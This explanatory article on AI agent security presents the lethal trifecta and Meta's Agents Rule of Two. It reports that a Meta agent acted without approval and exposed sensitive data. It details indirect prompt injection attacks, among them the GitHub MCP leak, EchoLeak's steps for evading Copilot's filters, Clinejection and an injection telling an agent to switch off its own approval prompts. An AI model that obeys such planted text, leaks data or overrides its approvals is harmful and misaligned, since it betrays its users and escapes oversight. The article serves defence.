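# The lethal trifecta and Meta's Agents Rule of Two as limits on combining AI agent capabilities

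## How text written by a stranger can take control of an AI agent

The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two are design rules that limit which capabilities a developer or user may combine in one AI agent. They exist because an agent can follow instructions that a stranger planted in something it read. Simon Willison, a software developer, described the lethal trifecta in June 2025 in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Meta published its rule that October in *Agents Rule of Two*.

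An AI agent is a language model that can call tools to complete a task. A tool is a function that does something like read an inbox, run a command or open a web page. The model only produces text. When that text has the form of a tool call, the surrounding program runs the function and adds the result to the context window, which is all the text the model has available when it produces its next output. This repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another call. One run of an agent over one context window is a session. A new session starts with a fresh window, so what the agent read earlier is gone unless the program saved it and loads it again.

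Suppose a user asks an AI agent for a summary of unread mail. The model's context window first holds the developer's standing instructions, a description of the tools and the user's request. The model then calls the mail tool, which adds the mail to the window, including messages from people the user has never met. Security engineers would call those messages untrusted input, meaning content that an attacker could have written or altered.

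Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to databases, websites, files and other outside services. A supplier writes an "MCP server", a program that offers a set of tools, and the user connects it to the application that runs the agent. Users can connect servers from several suppliers at once, so no supplier controls which other tools the agent has.

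### Instructions and data in one sequence

Before the model processes the context window, software turns everything in it, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email, into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give some parts priority over others. This makes models tend to follow those priorities but does not guarantee that they will. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) attributes the vulnerability to applications mixing trusted instructions with third-party text without a reliable way to maintain the boundary between them.

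Willison coined the name "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which the attacker types a database command into a form field, such as the box for a surname, and a carelessly written program pastes it into its own query. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the surname to the database separately, so that the database never runs the surname as a command. A language model has no such separate channel, and Meta calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" (large language models).

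People use the term for two different situations. In a direct injection, the user tricks the model, typically by talking a chatbot into an answer that its developer wanted it to refuse. In an indirect injection, an attacker targets the user by planting text in a web page, an email, a file or a tool result, which the agent reads while working on the user's behalf with the user's accounts and permissions. The attacker doesn't have to log in to anything. Willison gives the example of an email that tells the recipient's assistant that the recipient wants his password-reset messages forwarded to a certain address, and asks it to delete them from the inbox afterwards. The two design rules concern indirect injection.

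### The GitHub exploit of May 2025

A demonstration from 26 May 2025 shows the whole mechanism. GitHub is a site where programmers keep code in repositories, some public and some private. Anyone can file an "issue", such as a bug report, on a public repository. A "pull request" is a proposed change to the code. GitHub offers an MCP server that lets an agent work with all of these. The server operates on the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out, so it also gives the agent access to the user's private repositories.

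Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on a demonstration account that held a public Pacman game and several private repositories. It ran in four steps:

1. The attacker files an issue on the public repository. Any GitHub user may do this, so the step needs no capability of the agent's at all.
2. The owner asks the agent, Claude Desktop running the model Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues. The agent fetches them and the attacker's text enters its context window. This step needs *exposure to untrusted content*.
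3. The agent follows the text and reads the owner's private repositories. This step needs *access to private data*.
4. The agent writes what it found into a pull request on the public repository, where the attacker and everyone else can read it. This step needs *a way to communicate externally*.

The planted issue did not look much like an attack. Willison quotes its opening in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. It praises the project, regrets that the author is so little known, and suggests fixing this by reading the README file (the introductory page) of all the author's repositories and adding a chapter. The resulting pull request disclosed the names of private repositories, the owner's plan to move to South America and his salary. Security people call this exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it.

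Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, and a user who read every request carefully could have stopped the attack at the third or fourth step. Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the requests. The attack was possible because one agent had all three capabilities. GitHub had no bug to fix, since the server worked as designed and every tool in the chain was genuine.

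### Fewer hijacks, or less damage from each

The expected loss from prompt injection is roughly the chance that an attack hijacks the agent, multiplied by the damage a hijacked agent can do. Defences differ in which of these factors they reduce.

Training a model to ignore planted instructions, filtering incoming text, and adding a warning to the developer's prompt each lower the chance that an attack succeeds. Willison distrusts products that advertise such protection. Their makers tend to claim that they catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can reword a failed attack and try again. If a filter stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes twenty has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better.

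Limiting the damage means accepting that some attacks will succeed and restricting what the agent can do afterwards. After its demonstration, Invariant Labs proposed a policy of one repository per session. Once the agent has accessed a repository, a few lines of code block any later call in that session that names a different repository or owner. This is a deterministic control, meaning ordinary code that applies the same rule whatever the malicious text has led the model to attempt. The agent can still read the malicious issue and follow it, but it cannot then open a private repository, so it has no secrets to publish. It could still clutter the public one. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such policies, so it has an interest in recommending them, but the reasoning holds for anybody's code.

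Willison lists data exfiltration attacks on more than a dozen products since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. He notes that the vendors usually responded by closing the route through which the data left. When users assemble their own agents from MCP servers, no vendor is in a position to close that route for them.

Both design rules limit the damage a hijacked agent can do. A developer can also follow them by keeping untrusted text away from the agent altogether, which prevents the hijack. Either way, the protection comes from a restriction outside the model, so nobody has to rely on the model's judgement.

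### From demonstrations to real attacks

Until 2026, nearly all the evidence came from researchers attacking products to report the flaws. Newer measurements of what people plant on the web show a great many attempts, most of them crude and very few aimed at stealing data.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (23 April 2026) reports a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. The analysts looked for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI", used Google's Gemini model to judge whether each hit was a real instruction or an article about prompt injection, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, and notices meant to deter AI agents. A small number of pages tried to steal data or delete the reader's files, and most of these came from individual site owners who seemed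 to be experimenting. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The category is small and Google gives no counts, so the increase may amount to only a few pages.

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl, 1.2 billion addresses, for 3,963 tell-tale phrases and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in a million. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections. Over half were meant to disrupt the AI system reading the page, usually by telling it to output random numbers or other nonsense. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material. Thirteen were attempts to extract data, nine of which targeted only the system's own instructions. The team also ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Compliance with the injections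 was highest, at 8%, among smaller models that received the page as plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the input kept the page's structure.

Those rates are reassuring about the average injection on the web, but they are much weaker evidence about an attacker who writes for one particular agent and tests the wording first. Both studies also searched public pages for known phrases. Those searches could not cover email or private documents, and might well have missed a request as politely worded as the GitHub issue.

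Much of the activity elsewhere comes from ordinary self-interest. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* describes hidden requests for favourable reviews in academic papers, 31 companies that Microsoft caught planting promotional text in the memory of AI assistants, and a study of 196,682 résumés, about 1% of which contained hidden instructions. A plaintiff in Connecticut hid instructions in a court filing in three-point white type, and the court sanctioned him.

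Criminals have also used this kind of attack. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported two live campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. In one, a page disguised as a programming library's documentation contained instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key, supposedly required to fix an error, and steps for paying the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler tested its own agent on the page with 26 different models, and four of the models made the payment. The other campaign imitated the cryptocurrency service DeBank. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted the fake site as genuine, but only when they did not have the real site for comparison.

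The most serious incident so far began, by most accounts, with another GitHub issue. The developers of Cline, a widely used AI coding tool, had set an agent to sort incoming issues. Willison (2026), in *Clinejection*, explains that the agent ran whenever any user opened an issue, that its prompt included the issue's title, and that it could execute commands. The security researcher Adnan Khan made the flaw public on 9 February 2026. Eight days later, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an unknown attacker used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, which installed a separate AI agent, OpenClaw, on the machines of developers who updated. That version stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), relaying another security blog, reports about 4,000 downloads.

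SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* describes how the attack could have worked. A crafted issue title makes the agent install the attacker's code. The sorting job shares a store of temporary files with the job that publishes new releases, so the code can tamper with those files and capture the publishing credentials. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attacker's entry to issue 8904, whose title contained an injection. SafeDep cautions that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the attacker stole the credentials.

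Later reports come mostly from companies that sell security products. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports Forever Security's claim that it found a planted instruction file on a customer's machine and stopped the attack before it did harm. Ox Security examined 542,207 software components between July and October 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that 22% of the MCP servers Ox flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or "tool poisoning" (malicious instructions in a tool's description). This figure covers only the flagged servers, so it doesn't measure how common such servers are overall.

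Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* found criminal forums advertising tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing prompt injections, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Proofpoint would have reason to emphasize the threat, but it describes these tools as experimental and says that most reporting on prompt injection comes from research and speculation. Its explanation is that deceiving people still works well enough.

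Willison and Meta wrote their rules before most of these incidents, basing them on demonstrations like the one against GitHub. Willison's rule is that nobody should combine private data, untrusted content and a means of external communication in one agent. Meta's rule allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally.

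## The lethal trifecta: always remove one of three capabilities

Willison's rule starts from what an attacker needs in order to steal data through somebody else's agent. Willison names three capabilities:

- *Access to private data*, which is one of the most common reasons for giving a model tools at all.
- *Exposure to untrusted content*, meaning any mechanism by which text or images under an attacker's control could reach the model.
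- *The ability to externally communicate* in a way that an attacker could use to steal the data.

These capabilities cover more than their names suggest. An agent with no email tool can still communicate externally if it can make a web request, load an image or show the user a link to click, because a web address can carry stolen data. Private data includes the conversation itself. Willison (2025) points out in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* that a chatbot with no access to files may still hold a transcript worth stealing.

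Many people had assumed that "prompt injection" meant typing a bad prompt into a chatbot, so he chose a name whose meaning nobody could guess. He hoped that "lethal trifecta" would make them look up the three capabilities, but people now often use the phrase for other sets of three risks.

### Why data theft needs all three

Suppose an assistant summarises its owner's mail and can also send messages. An attacker emails it a request for the owner's password-reset messages, as in Willison's example.

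If the assistant works on a separate mailbox for public enquiries, it has no access to private data. It may obey the attacker, but it finds no reset messages to forward. If it keeps the owner's mailbox but sees only messages written by colleagues, the attacker's email never enters the context window. That protection fails as soon as a colleague forwards something from outside. If the assistant reads everything but can only display plain text to its owner, with no links or images, the attacker may still distort the summary, but the assistant can't send the reset messages to the attacker.

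So completely removing any one capability is enough to prevent the theft. An agent with all three may still ignore a particular planted instruction, but Willison claims that its owner has no good reason to count on that.

### Why stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade

The argument starts from the premise that models follow instructions in the content they read and cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are. Models ignore most of the crude injections on the public web, so the premise depends on what happens when attackers make an effort. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, reports a test in which Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and twelve colleagues attacked 12 published defences, revising their attacks as they went. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had originally reported success rates near zero.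 Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, describe slow progress over a decade even on "toy" versions of the problem of making models robust. Anthropic's claim of August 2026 to have defeated the trifecta in its coding agent would weaken the premise if independent testers confirmed it.

As early as 2022, Willison rejected using one model to screen text for another, in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI*. In his 2025 talk he granted that filtering might stop 99% of attacks, but called that a failing grade too, for the same reason as 95%. The rate may be lower against an attacker who studies the filter, because the 99% figure describes only the attacks chosen for a test. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) reproduces results for two filtering products, PIGuard and Model Armor, that let through none of the fixed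 attacks. Automated attacks that adapted to them succeeded 71% and 90% of the time.

Willison (2025) answers the objection that no security fix works 100% of the time by pointing to SQL injection. The standard fix gives complete protection when applied correctly, and a programmer who applied it incorrectly can restore full protection by correcting the mistake. If a model obeys one attack in a hundred, the programmer has no comparable mistake to correct.

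*The Economist* raised a different objection, recommending that AI engineers think like Victorian bridge builders, who built in redundancy because they could not trust their iron. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, agrees with much of this but rejects it as security advice, because an adversary will look for the 1% gap and find it. He is right that this differs from bridge building, where weak iron does not fail on purpose. But attackers who keep trying risk being detected. OpenAI, for instance, can watch for new attacks across all its users and block a campaign once it notices one. Willison welcomes this but notes that it comes too late for the first victims. His argument shows that a filter should not be the only protection for data whose loss would be serious, but it doesn't show that a filter is useless.

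Willison concludes from these premises that the only reliable defence is to remove a capability. That is too strong for developers, who can use alternatives his article mentions. One is a set of design patterns that prevent an agent from taking consequential actions once it has read untrusted input. Another is CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that he calls one of the few credible approaches. Both require building the application around them. People who connect ready-made tools to a ready-made agent cannot do that, so they can stay safe only by avoiding the combination.

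### The exploits of 2023 to 2025

Willison's article lists seventeen exploits, and many of the early ones used what he calls Markdown exfiltration. Markdown is a simple text notation that chat programs turn into headings, links and images. The attacker writes instructions for the model to look up, say, the latest sales figures and add to its answer an image whose web address contains them. The user's browser requests the image, and the attacker reads the figures in the log of the server that received the request.

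Amazon's remedy was typical: it stopped its assistant Q from displaying links, according to *Trust No AI* (2024), a survey of such exploits. Four cases that Willison describes from 2025 show how differently the same three capabilities can appear:

| Product | Untrusted content | Private data | Way out | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab Duo, a coding chatbot (May) | Text hidden in a public project's code | A private code change | The address of an image | Code that restricts links and images to trusted domains |
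| Atlassian's MCP server (June) | A customer's support ticket | Internal company data | A reply on the ticket | None that Willison knew of; he suggests human confirmation of replies |
| Supabase's MCP server, for databases (July) | A customer's support ticket | A table of access tokens | A new message on the ticket | A read-only setting, which Supabase already recommended |
| Salesforce AgentForce (September) | A web form for potential customers | Customers' email addresses | An image from an expired domain that Salesforce still trusted | A corrected list of domains, then a block on links to untrusted ones |

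This record is good evidence that the combination is exploitable in products from many competent companies. It doesn't show how often attackers succeed, because it consists mostly of researchers' demonstrations that one writer collected, with no count of failed attempts. Willison's remark that vendors fixed almost all of the flaws "promptly" is generous. *Trust No AI* describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft didn't fix until July. A phishing email made the assistant search the user's inbox and hide what it found as invisible characters in a link for the user to click. A year later, other researchers found a way to attack the same product that required no click.

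### EchoLeak: one email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their work. Before the model replies, a search program finds relevant passages in the employee's mail, files and chats and adds them to the context window, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email an employee, so private data and untrusted content could end up in the same context window. Copilot could not send email itself, and Microsoft had added defences to the other routes by which data could leave.

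Researchers at the security company Aim spent about three months analyzing Copilot, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the attack they found. The attacker sends an employee one email, and the attack runs when the employee later asks Copilot an ordinary question.

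1. **Passing the filter.** Microsoft used classifiers to detect prompt injections. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the classifiers let it through.
2. **Entering the context window.** The search program fetches passages that resemble the question. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with sections on likely subjects, such as employee onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each.
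3. **Choosing the data.** The instructions told the model to take the most sensitive information in its context and add it to a web address belonging to the attacker.
4. **Keeping the link.** Copilot deleted external links in the usual Markdown form. It missed a less common form, in which the address stands separately from the words to click. At this point the attack worked if the employee clicked.
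5. **Removing the click.** An exclamation mark in front of the link turns it into an image, which the browser tries to fetch automatically.
6. **Passing the allow-list.** The browser loaded images only from an allow-list, a fixed list of permitted destinations. The list included every address under Microsoft Teams, and one Teams service would fetch any other web address on request. The image therefore pointed to Teams, which passed the data on to the attacker's server.

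The email also included a request that its reader never refer to it, "for compliance reasons", and Copilot then did not list the email among the sources for its answer. The attack could expose anything in the context window, including the chat history and any files the search had fetched.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and completed the repair before both companies announced the flaw on 11 June. Its official severity is 9.3 out of 10, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. Microsoft said that no customers were affected. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls it the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft from an AI system in production, though only the researchers are known to have taken data this way. Willison considered it an elaborate variant of attacks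 already seen in a dozen products, and thought Aim's new name for it, "LLM scope violation", was unnecessary.

The classifiers failed much as his argument would predict. The other two defences fit his argument less well, because both were deterministic controls on external communication, the capability he usually advises people to remove. Microsoft had narrowed that capability without removing it. Still, programmers could fix these two failures by correcting the handling of a link format and a list of domains, whereas the classifiers are harder to fix because nobody can list all the ways of wording an email.

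Cutting off the untrusted content would also have stopped the attack. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented it, but Aim Labs writes on its *EchoLeak* page that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external email. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches introduced such options, which may explain the discrepancy. They add that Copilot may miss relevant information when it ignores these emails, which is a drawback for an assistant that people use to keep up with their mail.

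### Which capability to remove, and who must do it

That drawback is why Willison usually starts by restricting external communication. In June 2026 he called it "by far the easiest leg to restrict" without making a system much less useful. People give agents private data because they want help with it. Untrusted content is hard to keep out because it arrives by routes that users may not think of. In one demonstration he describes, a stranger's message to a company's support desk automatically became a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking work, where a developer's coding agent, Cursor, read it. Cursor's maker recommended connecting only to sources of trusted content, which Willison considers very difficult.

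By contrast, a chatbot can summarise a document without loading images from unknown websites. OpenAI applies the same reasoning in Lockdown Mode, which limits outgoing requests from ChatGPT. Limiting communication is less practical for an agent whose job is to communicate. An assistant that answers customers has to send them replies, which can carry private data.

Willison addresses users because the Model Context Protocol lets them assemble the trifecta themselves by combining servers that may each be sensible products. Some servers, like GitHub's, supply all three capabilities at once. Users therefore have to understand the trifecta and check their own tools against it, which Willison says in his talk is unreasonable to ask of them. This makes his rule necessary advice for users but a poor basis for a mass-market product, where developers can set safe defaults that most people will never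 have to think about.

### Harm without data theft

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. Willison concedes this and says that prompt injection can do "even nastier" things to agents with tools. If the mail assistant can delete messages, an attacker can use it to destroy them without sending them anywhere. An agent that can spend money may pay a fraudulent invoice without revealing anything private, as some models did in the fake licence-key campaign. Such an agent may still be able to take the dangerous action after losing external communication in Willison's sense, and exposure to malicious instructions alone can cause serious damage.

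## Meta's Agents Rule of Two: two properties per session, all three only under supervision

Meta's rule also covers harm that doesn't involve data theft. Its form comes from an older rule for developers of Chromium, the open-source project on which Google builds the Chrome browser.

### Chromium's Rule of 2

Browsers constantly process files and messages from strangers, and much of Chromium is in C++. In that language a small programming mistake can let a malformed file overwrite parts of the program's memory, sometimes so that the attacker's own code runs. Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells programmers to combine no more than two of these in one piece of code:

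- *Untrustworthy inputs*, which means data from an unverified source or in a complicated format.
- *An unsafe implementation language*, which means one that doesn't protect memory, such as C, C++ or assembly.
- *High privilege*, for instance the rights of the user's own account, with which a program can do anything the user can.

The project added the rule in 2019, when memory corruption was the obvious cause of about 125 of its 130 public critical-severity bugs.

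For example, any website can supply a PNG image, and a decoder written in C++ may contain memory bugs, so the decoder must not run with high privilege. The programmer can satisfy the rule by running the decoder in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can read, change or reach. The programmer could also rewrite the decoder in a memory-safe language such as Rust, or accept only images with cryptographic proof that they come from a company Chromium trusts.

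Chromium's security team enforces the rule during code review and generally refuses to approve new code that combines all three. It makes exceptions for a few components, such as a well-tested library for matching text patterns. Some old code still breaks the rule. On Windows, the process that handles network traffic is written in C++, receives a lot of untrusted data and doesn't run in a sandbox by default. An older edition of the Chromium page describes a worse violation, in which all the networking code had until recently run inside the highly privileged main browser process. The team's priority is to prevent new violations while it works through the existing ones.

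Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, noted in August that Chromium's rule resembles his lethal trifecta, and Meta names both as its inspiration. The reasoning is the same. Chromium's programmers assume that an attacker will eventually find an input that defeats the decoder, so they limit what can happen next. A reviewer can apply either rule by looking at a design, without estimating how often attacks succeed.

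The analogy with Chromium's rule doesn't hold for the programming language. A programmer can rewrite an image decoder in Rust and keep all its features, but developers have no safe substitute for a language model, so every agent has the counterpart of the unsafe language. Taken literally, Chromium's rule would forbid any agent with high privilege from reading untrusted input. Meta's rule is more permissive, because it splits privilege into access to something sensitive and the ability to act, and allows an agent that reads untrusted input to have one of the two. Tim Kellogg's proposal is closer to the literal version. As Willison (2025) explains in *MCP Colors*, Kellogg marks a tool red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions and blue if it can take an action that nobody would want an attacker to trigger, and an agent should avoid mixing the two colours.

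Chromium's programmers can also make a hostile file, such as a PNG, harmless by having a sandboxed process turn it into a plain grid of pixels, which is too simple to hide an exploit. But an agent needs the text of a web page as text, and a summary may repeat a planted instruction. Enforcement differs too, since no security team reviews the MCP servers that a user connects at home.

### The rule as a condition

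Meta states its rule for a single session. An agent must satisfy "no more than two" of three properties:

- **A**: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B**: it can have access to sensitive systems or private data. Source code, company secrets and production settings all count.
- **C**: it can change state or communicate externally. Changing state includes overwriting or deleting something.

Some tasks need all three properties. If the agent can't split such a task by starting a new session, Meta says it must not operate autonomously and needs supervision, either through human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

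An agent therefore needs supervision if A, B and C all hold in a session (A ∧ B ∧ C → S, where S is supervision). Of the eight possible combinations of present and absent properties, the rule bars only ABC from running unsupervised. The other seven aren't necessarily safe. Meta's diagram originally labelled the overlaps of two properties "safe", but Meta changed this to "lower risk" after Willison objected to one of the pairs.

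The agent must not be able to change or disable the supervision. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) cites a vulnerability in the agent mode of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. A comment in a source file contained instructions for the agent to switch off its own approval prompts and then run a command. An agent that can switch off its approval prompts doesn't qualify for the exception, even if the prompts are on when the session begins.

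All three properties concern what an agent *can* do. An agent with a tool for sending mail has property C even if it never sends any. A developer can therefore check the rule easily in advance by looking only at the agent's tools, permissions and data sources.

Meta presents the rule as provisional. It applies "until robustness research allows us to reliably detect and refuse prompt injection". Meta doesn't say how to decide when that point has come, so a company that believes its model is already robust enough could claim that the rule no longer applies to it.

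The rule applies per session because a fresh context window removes any planted instruction that the program hasn't saved. But if an agent reads web pages and saves notes, the notes may carry a planted instruction into a later session. A commentator who annotated Meta's post asks whether property C includes changes to the agent's own internal state, which would cover such notes. Meta's wording leaves this open. On a cautious reading, notes from a session with property A are untrusted input for every later session that loads them.

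### How the rule relates to the lethal trifecta

Willison's three capabilities are special cases of Meta's properties. Exposure to untrusted content gives an agent A, access to private data is one way to have B, and external communication is one way to have C. Any agent with the lethal trifecta in one session therefore breaks Meta's rule if it runs unsupervised.

The reverse is false, because an agent can have B without private data and C without external communication. Suppose a company's maintenance agent reads fault reports from customers and can reconfigure or shut down production servers. It holds no private data, and a firewall blocks all its outgoing connections. An attacker could submit a report that tells it to shut down the servers. The agent can't leak anything, so it doesn't have the lethal trifecta. But it processes untrusted input (A), has access to a sensitive system (B) and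 can change state (C), so Meta's rule requires someone to approve its actions.

Willison advises people to avoid combining all three capabilities, while Meta permits it under supervision. Meta's rule also applies per session, so one product can have all three at different times. A research tool could browse the web in one session and search company files in another, as long as nothing written in the web session reaches the file session.

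### Three versions of Email-Bot

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that summarises new mail, searches the existing inbox and sends replies. A spam message contains instructions for it to collect private mail and forward it to the attacker. Meta describes three ways of preventing the theft, each removing a different property.

The BC version uses an allow-list to process mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, which keeps the spam out of the context window. But the annotations to Meta's post raise the problem of separating untrusted mail from private mail in the same inbox. Filtering new messages isn't enough, because the bot also searches old mail, much of it from strangers. "Close friends" is also a weaker standard than Chromium's cryptographic proof of origin, because an attacker who takes over a friend's account can write from an address on the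 list.

The AC version has no access to sensitive data or systems. Meta's example is a bot that runs in a test environment for training, with isolation from the real inbox as the control. The bot is useful to its developers, but it can't help anyone with their actual mail.

Meta's AB version of Email-Bot reads everything but may send new mail only to trusted recipients, or after a human has checked the draft. The allow-list of recipients narrows C, while the human check leaves C in place and relies on the exception for supervision. The allow-list would prevent a hijacked bot from forwarding private mail to a stranger. It could still let the bot send phishing messages to the user's friends, an attack Meta mentions, because those friends would probably be on the list.

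### The travel assistant, the browser and the coder

Meta applies the rule to three more imaginary agents:

| Agent | Properties it keeps | Property under restriction | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public travel assistant | A and B | C | Human confirmation of every action; no web addresses that the agent made up |
| Web research assistant | A and C | B | A sandboxed browser with no logged-in accounts; little private data |
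| Internal coding agent | B and C | A | A filter on who wrote each piece of data, with human review of mistakes |

The travel assistant searches the web and has the private details it needs for bookings. It asks the user to confirm each reservation or deposit, which guards against unwanted purchases. To guard against data theft, Meta lets the agent request only web addresses that a trusted source returned, with nothing added, because an address that the agent constructed could carry the user's passport number. The annotations highlight this restriction as an improvement on removing a capability outright, because the agent can still use the web.

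The research assistant has to fill in forms and visit arbitrary sites, so restricting C would defeat its purpose. Meta instead runs its browser without saved session data, such as the cookies that keep a person logged in to a bank. OpenAI's Atlas browser already had a similar "logged out mode", which Willison called "very smart". The user's own request can still contain private information. Meta accepts this and says the developer should tell users how the agent might share their data.

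Because the internal coder changes production systems and Meta wants it to work at scale with few human interruptions, its developer has to keep out untrusted text. Meta proposes "author-lineage", which means tracing who wrote each item and admitting only items from acceptable authors. According to the annotations, this is probably impractical for code, since most commits (recorded changes) have no cryptographic signature showing who made them. Even with perfect records, the filter would exclude much of what programmers use. Zscaler found fake library documentation online, which is a reason to restrict the web pages a coding agent with production access can read, but programmers also get real documentation from the web.

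A later paper, *Conflux* (2026), uses authorship less drastically. An agent may read an outsider's text, but the system adds the text's authors to a running list and then permits only actions that everyone on the list is allowed to take. If the agent reads a stranger's bug report, for example, it can no longer change production, because the stranger isn't allowed to. Copying or summarising the text doesn't remove its authors from the list. This approach avoids an all-or-nothing filter but still needs reliable records of who wrote what.

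### Switching configuration within a session

An agent may also switch from one permitted pair to another within a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with A and C, browses the internet, and then makes a one-way switch, losing the ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. It then has A and B, because the web pages are still in its context window.

The order matters because C, the ability to act, is the only property developers can reliably remove during a session. They can do this because ordinary code controls whether a tool call takes effect. But once an agent has read untrusted text, nobody can be sure that its later output is free of that text's influence, and any secret it has read stays in its context window even if a developer revokes access to the source. Developers therefore have to remove C before A and B are combined, and must not restore it in that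 session.

If the agent opens the internal files while it can still communicate externally, an instruction planted in an earlier web page could make it send out their contents before the switch takes effect. The files are also at risk if the agent reads them first and then browses, because the first malicious page it opens can contain instructions to send out what is already in its context window.

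Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, works through this problem with machine-checked proofs. He compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan and never obeys planted instructions. The agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing that the reference agent doesn't also leak. Three small examples differ in when the plan permanently revokes the agent's tool for sending messages:

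| Order of steps | What a planted instruction can still leak |
|---|---|
| Read an untrusted email, read a secret, revoke sending | The secret, and private data already in memory |
| Read an untrusted email, revoke sending, read a secret | Private data already in memory |
| Revoke sending, then read an untrusted email | Nothing |

Meta's example follows the order in the second row. It is safe only if the agent has no private data when it starts to browse, as configuration AC requires. A developer could easily miss this condition, because even a remembered home address or last week's chat history would violate it. The developer also can't use the order in the third row, because an agent has to send requests to browse.

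Dongol also proves that if the system permanently revokes every tool an injection could call, and does so when the agent first reads untrusted text, the agent is secure in this sense whatever the text contains. Dongol extends the result from leaks to unwanted actions. The proofs assume that each injection triggers a single call and that a trusted planner fixes the steps before the agent reads anything untrusted. Most agents in use let the model choose each call as it goes, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The two leaks are still a reason for caution with such agents, because they can go wrong in more ways than Dongol's.

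Meta's description mentions disabling communication, but C also includes changing state. An agent that has read the web and can no longer send anything out could still delete internal records if it has write access. For the agent to have only A and B, its access to internal systems must also be read-only.

### What Meta says the rule doesn't cover

Meta calls the rule a supplement to established security principles such as least privilege, and doesn't consider it sufficient protection. Meta says the rule doesn't cover problems such as spam, hallucinations, excessive privileges and an agent's own mistakes. Prompt injection can also still have less serious effects under the rule, such as false information in an answer. A design that follows the rule can fail too, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

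Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* reports that an in-house agent at Meta acted without approval and exposed sensitive company and user data to employees who had no right to see it. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident and said that "no user data was mishandled". According to eWeek's *This Week in AI*, nobody had hacked the agent. An agent with only B and C could do the same, since agents can make mistakes without malicious input.

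Meta also concedes that some attractive products will be hard to fit into the rule, such as background processes, where stopping to ask a human would be disruptive or ineffective. For now Meta prefers ordinary software restrictions and human approval, but it is researching whether a second AI system could supervise the agent.

### Tools that declare their properties

In its post, Meta suggests building the rule into protocols such as MCP. Each tool would declare its Rule of Two configuration, and a call would succeed, fail or require approval according to the developer's policy. An application could also track each session. If the agent had already used a tool marked A and another marked B, the application would ask the user before allowing a call to a tool marked C.

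MCP already had some of the labels needed to apply the Rule of Two before Meta published it. Since March 2025, suppliers have been able to attach four hints to a tool, describing whether it only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it deals with an "open world" of outside entities. Vaughan (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, finds that these hints cover two of the trifecta's three capabilities. None of them marks a tool that gives access to private data. Vaughan also describes how OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI uses the hints to decide when to ask for approval.

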